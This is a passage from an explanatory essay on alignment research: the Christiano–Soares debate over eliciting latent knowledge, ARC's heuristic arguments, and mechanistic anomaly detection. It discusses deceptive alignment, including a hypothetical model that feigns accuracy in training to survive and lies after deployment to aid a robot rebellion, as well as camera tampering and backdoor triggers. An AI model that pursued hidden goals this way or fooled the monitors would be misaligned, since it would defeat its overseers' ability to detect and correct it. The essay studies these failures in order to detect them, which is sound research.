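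A model might instead improve by reasoning about how to think. Christiano answers that an aligned model will try to think in an aligned way. If people had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to develop a culture that increased it.

Finally, a model that wants to stay aligned could adopt a new algorithm that is dangerous for reasons nobody foresaw, much as people who want to flourish might build an AI that wants paperclips. Christiano called this a real problem, but he expected an aligned model to be working on it too. He wanted developers to put such a model in a good position to succeed, as they would for future people facing their own alignment problems. AI would leave less time before new problems arrive but would also speed up the search for solutions.

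Christiano's replies about models that change how they think all assume that alignment has succeeded up to that point, but Soares was questioning whether it would continue to succeed. This resembles the disagreement over amplification, where Christiano needed alignment to hold through every round. His replies are reasonable if a model already wants to remain aligned and is good at anticipating problems, but they don't help if training produced a model that only looked aligned while it was less capable.

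Christiano's answer about inner searches is more useful because it doesn't require an aligned model to start with. But ARC still had a lot to do, because developers would need an argument that aligned searches are about as easy to learn as unaligned ones, and he claimed only that he saw no reason in principle why this should be hard.

### Whether the reporter can keep up

Soares next argues that the AI's concepts might rapidly become unreadable to the reporter. He imagines researchers scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. They decode the visual cortex and understand fairly well what the animals see. They notice that the animals eat because they are hungry, not to reproduce, but plan to fix this once some species is clever enough to understand the alternative. Their tools keep working as far as the primates. Then one species invents a language and many abstract concepts,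 and the tools built for vision are little use for interpreting its thoughts about topology.

Christiano answered that the reporter would change too. ARC wanted to keep it up to date throughout training, and usually considered one step of gradient descent at a time. If developers have a good reporter for the model before a step, they then have to find a good one for the slightly different model after it. He thought Soares's objection meant either that ELK might have no solution or that some knowledge might come from processes other than gradient descent, which repeats the previous objection.

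ARC's own work suggests the first possibility deserves more attention than he gave it here. Its Game of Life counterexample from the contest had already shown that an honest reporter may need a large update even when the predictor's forecasts change only slightly. This is a more precise version of Soares's worry about new concepts, and it came from the kind of detailed story Christiano was asking Soares for.

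A commenter explaining their understanding of Soares and Yudkowsky suggested another way the reporter could fall behind. Gradient descent might play the role of evolution, with most of the learning happening inside the model between weight updates. In the commenter's illustration, the model thinks, acts and learns for a billion subjective seconds, about 32 years, before the next update. A sharp left turn could then happen between two consecutive updates, and updating the reporter only when the weights change would be too infrequent. The reporter would also have to follow changes the model makes in its own thinking, which leads back to the conditions Christiano set out for aligning an inner search.

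Soares also predicts that the reporter's abilities may "fall off a cliff" just as the AI's abilities begin to generalize. Christiano asked him to explain why in terms of the computation the AI is doing. If the AI's reasoning remains accurate in a new environment, some mechanism must keep it connected to reality, and ARC could study whether that mechanism also keeps the reporter accurate.

ARC did this regularly with specific examples. It would suppose, for instance, that a model generalizes because it has learned a causal model of the world that holds in new settings, because it applies valid logical steps in longer chains, or because it keeps learning by trial and error after deployment. The researchers then asked whether a proposed alignment method would generalize in each case, and recorded any gap as a problem to solve. Christiano saw no major obstacles when he went through this exercise,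 and he couldn't tell whether Soares had noticed something he hadn't.

### Reading an alien mind

Soares then supposes that the reporter does keep up, so that it can decode the workings of an alien and probably huge, messy mind. He thinks this would take a lot of capability, quite plausibly so much that the first system to have it would already have taken a sharp left turn. Developers would then need to know that the reporter remained accurate and willing to accept correction through its own turn, which would again leave them with a powerful AI that they need to keep truthful.

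Christiano thought this misdescribed the reporter as a second AI that studies the predictor from outside and tries to work out what it means. In the ELK report, the direct translator uses inferences the predictor has already drawn. Christiano asked for an example of specific thinking that would require a reporter to be as dangerously intelligent as the AI.

The answer works well when the translation is simple. A translator that finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the vault doesn't need to be able to build that model. But ARC did not assume that translation is always simple, and several of its counterexamples depend on translations that are very complicated or slow. Size alone doesn't make a reporter dangerous, since a dictionary can be huge without pursuing any goals. Soares would need a reason to expect that training an accurate translator produces an agent, but he gives only a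 general argument that the task is demanding.

Christiano asked for an example throughout his reply. He said that ARC "loves" examples of thinking that would make ELK difficult, but that Soares's description of the sharp left turn was too vague to provide one. He would also have accepted a more precise argument that the unknown ways an AI might think are much worse for ELK than the ones people can describe.

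He anticipated the response that nobody can give an example of thinking that is too alien for people to understand. Researchers can get around this by taking a fact about good reasoning that people discovered only by luck, and asking whether an alignment method would still work if they had never discovered it. They can also suppose that an AI relies on some unknown fact about mathematics or the causal structure of the world, as the breaker does with transistors in the ELK report. He added that most of ARC's approaches don't depend on people being able to explain why the AI's thinking works. For example, a penalty on computation time has no special threshold at the point where people can no longer understand the AI's thinking.

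### What the exchange leaves open

Soares put ELK in a group of at least nine approaches that he believed either assumed away the key problems or hoped to avoid them. He thought ELK assumed that most gains in capability come from "the slow grind of gradient descent". Christiano's four examples are good evidence that he did not assume this. He had considered other sources of capability, and the ELK report had already mentioned models that predictors train or run internally. But ARC had chosen to start with gradient descent and had not shown that a solution there would also work for the other sources.

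Christiano made this choice because he thought the obvious alignment problems created by gradient descent were the most likely to occur, and because the other problems he could see appeared similar to these or contained them. He knew of no compelling alternative to solving the gradient descent problems, and of no particular argument that whatever remained would be harder.

Soares's classification also looks less secure when ELK is compared with an approach he approved of, the work on "natural abstractions" by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside MIRI. Wentworth suspected that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds would end up with similar ones. Soares doubted this, but he counted the work as an attack on the real problem because success would let people identify an AI's concepts even as its picture of the world changed.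 ARC was also trying to identify an AI's concepts, and it required a strategy to work for any picture of the world the AI might plausibly have. If ELK met that standard, it would seem to qualify for the same reason. Soares could reply that ARC only considered systems produced by gradient descent, but that shows that ELK is incomplete, not that it avoids the problem.

His objection is also weaker if a sharp left turn is unlikely. Shah, whom Soares had put in another imaginary dialogue, replied that he didn't expect one and was trying to solve alignment in the situations he did expect. As he understood it, the scenario requires nearly every AGI to have the same natural structure for its capabilities, and an AI to switch at some point from a general muddle to clean capabilities with muddled alignment. He had found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky considered this so likely. Richard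 Ngo, who also appeared in that dialogue, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%.

Another commenter argued that how individual people form values through learning is much better evidence about AI than how natural selection shaped humans. If this commenter is right, Soares's case is considerably weaker, because his examples of birth control, human culture and the brain scans all involve evolution.

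Christiano's position is still open to doubt. He didn't have a solution to ELK, and he conceded that Soares might reasonably find ARC's hopes too vague to engage with. He felt the same about Soares's reasons for thinking alignment is hard. Although he had long been familiar with MIRI's views, he couldn't tell what Soares expected to happen inside the AI.

### Concrete failures and unknown ones

Christiano thought the deeper disagreement was about how to do research. He wanted researchers to identify the hardest concrete difficulties they could understand and work on those, while accepting that others would turn up. He thought Soares put more trust in a rough intuition about where the hard part lies. Christiano said this intuition had not yet been tested much against reality or formal reasoning, and guessed that it wasn't precise enough to guide research.

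Wentworth objected that this assumes describing the problem faithfully is not the hard part. If it is, researchers who only work on what they can already describe will fail automatically. He thought concrete failures were useful early on, but that similar obstacles soon appear in one strategy after another. In his view, researchers should then concentrate on what those obstacles have in common, and mostly set aside strategies that don't address it, even before they can define it. He compared waiting for a definition to claiming that nobody has any idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is complete.

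He also thought that Christiano's approach would systematically produce strategies that ignore unknown dangers, and called this "the exact opposite of security mindset". Christiano, by contrast, had described his method as being on the way to security mindset.

Christiano thought Wentworth had misunderstood what he meant by "concrete". He thought someone who raises a difficulty should be able to give examples, explain why it defeats particular strategies, and say where it would appear in a plan, but didn't need to define it formally. If the difficulty doesn't appear there, they should change their mind. He agreed that researchers should look for patterns among failures, which he said was close to what ARC did every day.

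But he did not think the sharp left turn was such a pattern, because existing strategies fail for more basic reasons, such as deceptive alignment or mismatched concepts. Nobody had a strategy that survived all of these and then failed for a reason that only the sharp left turn could explain. He accepted that there could be a good argument that every plan fails, even without a concrete story of how, and that such an argument would be a problem for his method. He knew of none but very much wanted to hear one.

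Christiano illustrated his position with a hypothetical cryptographer who notices that supposedly secure communication is open to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly relays messages between two people and can read or change them. The cryptographer works on better ways of distributing encryption keys, which would prevent this attack. A sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that anyone with a true security mindset would worry about unknown dangers. Christiano believed that effective people with a security mindset spend most of their time on concrete risks and how to deal with them.

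He admitted that the sketch wasn't a fair summary of Wentworth's view. The sceptic in the sketch gives no reason to expect a hidden danger, while Soares had given several, though imprecise ones. But the point about how security researchers work is sound, and Yudkowsky's own example of security mindset supports it. A designer who decides to store only hashed passwords may well have started from one specific attack, the theft of the password file.

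Working from concrete failures is therefore compatible with security mindset, and Wentworth goes too far in calling it the "exact opposite." But the method doesn't ensure that a researcher will find every assumption that matters.

Another commenter added a third character to Christiano's story, a quantum computing engineer at the US National Security Agency. The cryptographer might fix every attack anyone can describe and still depend on an assumption built into the model of security. For example, some widely used methods of exchanging keys are safe only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and a large enough quantum computer could solve them.

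This makes Wentworth's concern more specific. If all of ARC's failure stories shared an unexamined assumption, more stories of the same kind would not reveal it. Soares had named one possible assumption, that capability comes from gradient descent. Christiano's method is much more helpful with an assumption that somebody has named than with one that nobody has, because researchers can then write stories in which it is false. He had already begun to do this with the four sources of capability.

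Wentworth told Christiano this was a good reply and he basically accepted it. Elsewhere in the discussion, he still argued that his own order of work was better because it uses strictly more evidence. When someone suggested that a researcher could spend arbitrarily long trying to define a part of the problem that doesn't exist, he answered that people would often see no pattern in such a case, and that if they did imagine one, trying to formalize it would give them plenty of chances to notice the mistake.

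The same commenter thought the two camps might have opposite complaints, with Christiano wanting his critics to be more concrete about problems and Soares and Yudkowsky wanting other researchers to be more concrete about solutions. Christiano disagreed. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were vague about both, and expected them to say that he was concrete only about the parts that don't matter and left all the real difficulty in the vague parts. As evidence that his work was concrete, he said ARC was writing down specific algorithms for ELK that used "heuristic arguments", then looking for cases in which those algorithms do the wrong thing.

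### Other views within MIRI

Soares was more positive about some of his colleagues' work than about ELK. He credited Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI supported at least in part, with identifying confusing aspects of how minds work that bear on the hard problem. He counted about three MIRI-supported approaches that address part of the hard problem. He said this was no coincidence, because MIRI funded or offered to fund most of the researchers he saw as doing such work. But at the previous decade's rate of progress, he expected these approaches to take a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. He had also worked on the problem for a few years without success.

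Demski and Hubinger treated ELK as a problem worth working on. Demski published posts about it and a contest proposal for testing a reporter by intervening on the predictor. In the proposal, he accepts ARC's framing of the task, which is to find a training strategy that favours honest reporters and then see how it fails.

In March 2022 Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, and Kate Woolverton proposed using a circuit prior for ELK, which means favouring models that a small circuit can compute. This is related to the ELK report's penalty on computation time, which a bad reporter could exploit by stopping early on some inputs. A circuit has the same number of gates for every input, so stopping early doesn't make it smaller.

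Soares included Hubinger's approach among those that assume away or avoid the key problems, but he was responding to something else Hubinger had told him in conversation. As Soares understood it, Hubinger wanted to find a training method that produces capable, aligned AI and then publish the method, since nobody would deliberately choose a misaligned AI. Soares objected that this assumes a solution to the hard problem and adds two further steps. A commenter thought Hubinger had been describing how to get a solution adopted once it was found, and pointed readers to Hubinger's separate proposals for building aligned AI.

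In his reply to Soares, Christiano challenged the circuit prior more directly. He said that ARC was sceptical of solving ELK with simple penalties, partly because a model might learn to run its own search. Even if a preference for small circuits favours an honest reporter during training, developers would still need a reason to expect an aligned inner search to be about as easy to learn as an unaligned one.

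## Heuristic arguments as a step beyond failure stories

While Christiano was debating Soares in 2022, ARC was already looking for ELK algorithms based on heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity without proving the estimate correct, and anyone can change the estimate by pointing to something the argument missed. ARC hoped that such arguments could explain why a model makes a certain prediction. Developers might then be able to tell whether a model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there or because somebody will have tampered with the camera.

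### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu try to formalize a way of guessing that mathematicians already use. One of their examples is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. It is extremely hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. But if we assume the two events are independent, the probability is about 1/ln² N, so there should be about N/ln² N twin primes up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

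The presumption of independence is the rule behind this guess. If nobody has given a reason to think that X and Y are related, then

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y],

where E[X] is the average or expected value of X. The mathematician Terence Tao had described much the same rule in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented it. They wanted to state it precisely enough for a computer program to apply it.

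A small example shows how an estimate changes. Suppose that events A and B each have a probability of 1/2, and that their definitions are so complicated that nobody can see how they are related. The default estimate for both occurring is

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Then someone points out that A and B have a common cause, a single coin flip that decides both, so that one happens exactly when the other does. Given A, the probability of B is now 1, and the estimate rises to

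1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

If the argument had instead shown that A and B can never happen together, the estimate would have fallen to 0.

The default can be badly wrong. For pairs of consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, it again predicts about N/ln² N pairs of primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

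Even an estimate of 100% can turn out to be wrong. The same method predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are no solutions. The estimate allows for bad luck, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection like this.

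### What an estimator takes in and puts out

Christiano and colleagues compare the program they want with a proof verifier. A verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and answers "true", "false" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a set of arguments, π₁ to πₙ, and always gives a number:

Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ).

The estimator gives its best guess at X in light of the arguments it has. It needs a default guess for when it has no arguments, and it must be able to combine several, because no single argument settles the question. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false, the estimator should take both into account.

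In the small example, let A and B each equal 1 if its event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let π be the argument about the coin. A good estimator would give Ẽ(AB) = 1/4 and Ẽ(AB, π) = 1/2.

The researchers suggested starting with logic circuits. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. The simplest method assumes that the inputs to every gate are independent. For one circuit with three inputs, it estimates 30/64, or about 47%, but the true figure is 25%. The method ignores a strong correlation between two gates that share an input. Given an argument that identifies this correlation, the estimator could take it into account.

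Developers could estimate the same figure by running the circuit on many random inputs, but this works poorly for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, whereas an argument about the circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly. Yudkowsky had similarly calculated in 2018 that it could take millions of samples to catch a predictor that rarely misbehaves. The researchers meant to use heuristic arguments, among other things, to estimate the risk of catastrophic failures too rare to appear in testing.

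### Six requirements and no estimator that meets them

Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is the constant itself.

- Estimates add up. With the same arguments, Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y).

- The estimator respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.

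- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.

- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.

- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) × Ẽ(Y).

Simple methods violate some of these. For example, an estimator could take the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. If we can prove only that AB is 0 or 1, this method gives 1/2 for A and B both holding. It also gives 1/2 for A without B, for B without A, and for neither. Exactly one of these four cases must hold, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

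The researchers' best attempt was an algorithm called cumulant propagation. It works through a circuit step by step, tracking averages, how strongly pairs of values vary together, and similar relationships among larger groups. An argument specifies which relationships to track, and the algorithm treats the rest as zero. It has every property on the list except respect for proofs.

To see how it fails, suppose that X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how they vary together, is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the algorithm assumes it is 0. It then estimates

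Ẽ((X − 2Y + Z)²) = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

But it is easy to prove that a square is never negative. The algorithm could replace −1.2 with 0, but that would throw away the information behind the estimate, and the estimates might no longer add up. A better fix is to guess that X and Z have a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since both follow Y closely. This gives a sensible estimate of 0.42. Similar failures occur with relationships among more variables, and the researchers knew of no way to fix those without making the algorithm exponentially slower.

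So assuming independence by default, with little computation, can conflict with what people can prove. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, though they had not shown that one is impossible. They also thought an estimator could have all six and still be unreasonable. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later explored a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

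### Arguments that someone has chosen to mislead

The researchers did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because they didn't think any estimator could guarantee this. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. Someone proves that A is +1, so the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a correct argument has made the estimate worse.

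Someone can deliberately mislead the estimator by presenting only the terms that push the estimate the wrong way. Letting two opposing debaters take turns doesn't solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite weighted sum in which each term has a one-third chance of containing a 2 and a two-thirds chance of containing a −1. One debater reveals the 2s and the other the −1s. With suitable weights, the true sum is finite, but the estimate grows forever because each 2 raises it more than each −1 lowers it.

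Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument is safe to rely on only if it wasn't selected to mislead. This could matter a great deal in AI safety, where a powerful search might have to find the arguments. The researchers thought the problem was probably limited to badly behaved quantities like this infinite sum. They wrote that it would "call into question the entire project" if it also affected ordinary quantities.

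### Explanation and proof

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs. Christiano and colleagues considered this better evidence that it almost always outputs 1 than a heuristic argument, because the argument might overlook something important. But the test doesn't show why the circuit behaves this way, and it would work just as well on a circuit someone had scrambled to hide its purpose.

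A short proof usually does show why a result holds, because it has to identify the features of the circuit that produce the result. The researchers thought this had little to do with the certainty a proof provides, and that a heuristic argument could also identify those features. They were most interested in "deductive" arguments, which start from the circuit's definition and work forward to its behaviour. Testing works backward, from observed outputs to the conclusion that something in the circuit must be causing them. The researchers could not define this distinction formally.

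They also had no formal measure of how good an explanation is. One can always prove that a circuit with n inputs outputs 1 by checking all 2ⁿ cases, but the fact that every case works out is as mysterious as the original fact. They considered scoring an argument π for a statement φ by

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where |π| is the argument's length. The first part is high if the argument makes the statement seem likely, and the second part penalizes long arguments. They thought this exact formula was unreasonable, since some steps are more surprising than others, but hoped for something like it.

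Proofs about large neural networks are probably out of reach. The researchers illustrate the difficulty with balls moving on a billiard table. Treating the balls as independent makes it easy to estimate where they will be after 20 seconds. But this kind of estimate would be completely wrong for a physical system in which life evolved, so proving it accurate for a large system would mean proving that life is unlikely to evolve there.

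Interpretability research tries to help people understand what a model is doing. It avoids the need for proof but may fail if a model's reasoning makes no sense to people. Christiano and colleagues hoped that heuristic arguments could avoid both problems. A computer would check the arguments, so nobody would have to understand them, and they would not have to rule out every possible coincidence, as a proof would.

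Some behaviour might have no good explanation. The researchers base their case for optimism mainly on mathematics, where people usually find a reason for the patterns they notice. For example, in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians still can't fully prove this, but they have a heuristic argument for it. Christiano and colleagues also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures.

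They warned against taking that figure too seriously, since they judged for themselves what counted as convincing. The figure is also weak evidence about AI, because a trained network's behaviour may come from an enormous number of small effects, and then even the best explanation might be too long to be useful.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano posted in November 2022, applies these ideas to the diamond in the vault. The proposal has four steps:

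1. Developers collect trusted data, meaning cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe.

2. They find an explanation, π, of why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in these cases.

3. In a new case, the predictor again forecasts a safe-looking diamond. Developers check whether π accounts for this forecast too.

4. If it doesn't, they treat the case as possible tampering and reject the plan that led to it.

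The forecasts in the second step follow a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, different cameras show the same object from different angles, and the object hardly changes over time. ARC wanted to explain this pattern by showing how the predictor's weights turn these particular inputs into these forecasts, rather than by pointing out that training made the predictor match reality.

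Suppose the predictor simulates physics. Its forecasts might look stable because the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but only because the robber studied the diamond and made a copy that reflects light the same way. The arrangement of atoms has changed, so the original explanation doesn't apply.

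The same is true if the robber hacks the camera, because the picture no longer comes from light reflected by the diamond. ARC argued that even an atom-for-atom copy would be an anomaly. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. It might be impossible to steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

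Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, ARC's version looks for unusual processing inside the predictor. It could therefore flag a case that looks normal from outside, or pass a strange-looking case that the predictor handles in the usual way.

### Avoiding the choice between two reporters

The ELK report tried to use better data and penalties to make training favor the direct translator over the human simulator, which could otherwise score equally well. Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this problem by not training a reporter on human answers. Instead, developers compare the computation behind a new forecast with the computation behind the trusted ones. The comparison doesn't depend on what a person would conclude from the video, so a fake video doesn't escape detection by being convincing.

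Developers also don't have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. The explanation can refer to any variables the predictor uses, even ones nobody recognizes. Christiano was willing to assume that these variables were as strange as possible, as long as they produced pictures of stable diamonds.

In exchange, developers learn only whether the diamond appears safe for the usual reason, whereas a reporter could answer many different questions. The method also depends on trusted data with very little tampering. The ELK report similarly assumed that people could label some cases correctly.

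The idea was already partly in the ELK report, which described examining why a reporter is consistent as its most promising direction. Within a year ARC was working almost entirely on this. In the comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano wrote that ARC had begun with simple options that avoided difficult philosophical questions, and had now "given up on the easy outs".

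### Deciding which reasons are normal

A real explanation would probably contain many reasons, and some of them might be bad. Even if nobody tampered with the camera in any of the trusted cases, the predictor may have assigned tampering a small probability, and a complete explanation would include it. Developers can't simply ask whether any part of π accounts for the new forecast, because that part could be the one about tampering.

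ARC's solution is to choose a small number, ε, that is larger than the share of the trusted behaviour due to bad reasons. Any part of π that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour is "plausibly good". Developers flag a new forecast if they can find a plausibly good part that doesn't account for it.

For example, suppose reason A accounts for 70% of the trusted forecasts, reason B for 29.99% and reason C for 0.01%, and ε is 0.1%. A plausibly good part must account for at least 99.9% of those forecasts, so it has to include both A and B but can leave out C. A new forecast that arises from A passes the test. One that arises from C fails, even if developers don't know that C is tampering, because A and B together are plausibly good and don't account for it.

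But the method would also flag C if it were a rare but harmless reason. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion and the diamond appears safe for a billion different harmless reasons, all equally common. Each is rare enough to leave out, so the method can't distinguish any of them from tampering. ARC thought developers could manage these false alarms by making ε smaller, or by having the AI choose plans that rely on the usual mix of reasons.

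Ramana Kumar, one of the winners of the ELK contest, raised the more serious objection that the explanation might still apply when the diamond is gone. The predictor might have a concept that resembles the permanence of objects in all the trusted cases but differs from it elsewhere. In some new case, the predictor might use this concept to predict a safe-looking diamond in the same way as before, so nothing would look anomalous.

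Christiano replied that it doesn't matter if one explanation covers both the trusted cases and the bad one, as long as another covers the trusted cases alone. He thought Kumar's scenario was probably impossible and asked what would be happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed. But he accepted that nobody could settle the question without a satisfactory definition of a heuristic argument.

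Kumar also argued, tentatively, that the proposal was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation for a safe-looking diamond still applies, and he thought these conditions contradict each other. If he was right, the contradiction could mean either that the method works or that its key terms are too loose to test. It is hard to tell which until someone defines "explanation" independently.

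### Models that decide to deceive

ARC hoped the method would also detect deceptive alignment. In its example, a model that predicts videos has a hidden goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that this is how to survive, then gives false predictions after deployment to help start a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model produce both behaviours, but ARC expected the behaviours to have different explanations.

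Vikrant Varma, another prizewinner in the ELK contest, pointed out that the deceptive reasoning also contributes to the model's behaviour in training, so it would be part of π and might not look unusual later. Christiano answered that on the trusted data the model always decides to tell the truth. A plausibly good part of π could replace that decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still account for everything the model did on that data. That part would not account for a lie, so developers would flag the lie.

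This is a good answer to Varma's example if explanations allow such a replacement. But detecting a lie might not be enough to prevent harm. Developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case, but ARC noted that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic. In others, people might have no good way to judge what the model should have done.

### Harmless plans that look suspicious

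The method may also reject good plans because they are new. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the AI then invents a clever way to stop a robber. The diamond remains safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted data. ARC acknowledged that the method might treat this defence as being as suspicious as tampering, and considered this problem much more severe than the occasional false alarm.

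A possible solution uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the sensors agree because the diamond is there. If the AI stops a robber, they still agree because the diamond is there, although the events leading up to this are new. If a robber tampers with both sensors, they agree for a different reason.

To use this difference, developers would look for a plausibly good part of π that explains each sensor's reading in the new case but not why the sensors agree. If the robber tampered with the sensors, they can find a part that includes the robber's effect on each sensor but leaves out the robber as a reason for the sensors to agree. If the AI defended the diamond, they can't find such a part, because any explanation of the separate readings has to include the defence that kept the diamond safe, and any explanation of the trusted cases has to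 include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree.

ARC thought this was plausible for simple explanations such as those used in cumulant propagation, but it had mostly set the idea aside because the details depend on how explanations work.

The commenter Vaniver thought that developers would typically want something unusual, such as the first drug to cure cancer, and that nobody could check that such a drug worked for the normal reason. Christiano replied that developers want the patient to look healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but that the recovery can have an unusual cause. He was more confident that ARC was working on the right problem than that its two-sensor strategy would succeed. He thought the version of the problem without new kinds of plan was already hard and useful enough to solve first.

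### The cost of finding an explanation

A good explanation doesn't help if searching for it makes the system uncompetitive. In late 2022 ARC divided its research among defining heuristic arguments, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them. It considered finding them quite difficult, with "a good chance that it won't be possible".

ARC had three reasons to continue anyway. First, it had some plausible search methods, which learn features of the model and work backwards from its output. Second, it suspected that where these methods failed, every approach to ELK would fail, since gradient descent could not learn an honest reporter there even with correct labels. Third, if the search was the only remaining obstacle, ARC would have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem. The second reason implies that rival approaches would do no better, but it would not help developers who needed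 a working method. If ARC was right about those cases, they are also evidence that ELK cannot be solved in the worst case.

Christiano also wanted to know whether one can always tell two mechanisms apart efficiently. He gave an example from number theory. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. Some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, also pass this test. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). So a number can pass the test for two different reasons, but other fast tests can separate the primes from the Carmichael numbers.

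He knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them, and he asked readers to look for one. But an efficient test may exist and still be hard to find. If someone scrambles a circuit that outputs 1 when either A or B is true, unscrambling it can distinguish the two cases, but finding out how to do so could be extremely difficult.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried that developers would need a second AI to judge whether the first was reasoning normally, and then a third to check the second. Christiano instead intended developers to search for an explanation that met a formal standard, and a computer could efficiently check whether it did. This would make an untrustworthy search less dangerous, but it required a formal standard that ARC was still looking for.

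ARC suggested that other researchers start with an easier task. They could train a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally unless an input contains a hidden trigger, and then try to detect inputs that contain the trigger. The mechanisms behind the normal and triggered behavior differ by design, and it is easy to tell whether a detection method works.

### How close an explanation comes to MIRI's demand

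If mechanistic anomaly detection worked, developers could give a positive argument for trusting a forecast. In all but a fraction smaller than ε of the trusted cases, the diamond appeared safe because it was safe. Every plausibly good explanation of those cases also accounts for the new forecast. So the diamond should be safe in the new case too.

This is closer to what Yudkowsky's character Coral asks for than a failed search for counterexamples is. If nobody can tell a story in which a method fails, the main reason to trust the method is that capable people have tried to find one. Here, developers could instead write down premises, such as that the trusted data is clean enough for the chosen ε, and dispute them one at a time.

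They would also depend less on people imagining every attack. Filan, introducing a 2023 interview with Xu, asked whether one can detect bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like". The ELK report describes an attack that exploits an unknown fact about transistors. An anomaly detector should flag this attack too, because the picture of the diamond would have an unfamiliar cause, even if nobody could identify that cause. Coral's hashed passwords have a similar advantage over defences that block one known attack at a time.

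But the argument would not be a proof. A heuristic argument can be confident and wrong, as with a³ + b³ = c³, and its estimate doesn't show how likely someone is to find the missing connection. On the commenter's five-level scale, security mindset requires a written argument from concrete premises that are highly likely to be true. ARC's central premise, that a new forecast with the normal explanation has the normal cause, wasn't yet concrete in 2022 because ARC had no definition of an explanation.

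Support for the premise also came largely from the older method. Christiano believed the approach could withstand Kumar's objection partly because he couldn't construct a case where it failed, and he suspected that different mechanisms are always distinguishable because he knew of no exception. ARC was still proposing algorithms and looking for cases that would break them. Christiano thought that if the approach failed, it would most likely be because ARC couldn't define what it meant by an explanation, or couldn't find explanations for the behaviour that matters.

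## Testing heuristic estimates, 2024 to 2026

ARC's plan depends on estimating how often a model will do something terrible, even if nobody has seen the model do it. By 2026, ARC could estimate the average output of some networks with random weights with less computation than running them many times. It could not yet do this for trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety.

ARC pointed out in 2022 that random testing is little use for very rare failures. Wu and Hilton explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that such failures can still matter, because a model may receive many more inputs after release than it did in training, and someone may deliberately search for inputs that trigger them. To catch a deceptively aligned model, developers could estimate the probability of a catastrophe on a very broad distribution of inputs, one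 that gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model might receive after release.

Knowing how a system works can make a tiny probability much easier to estimate. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman imagines a detector that calls an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore

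10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Developers could estimate the three factors with about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

### Rare outputs of small language models

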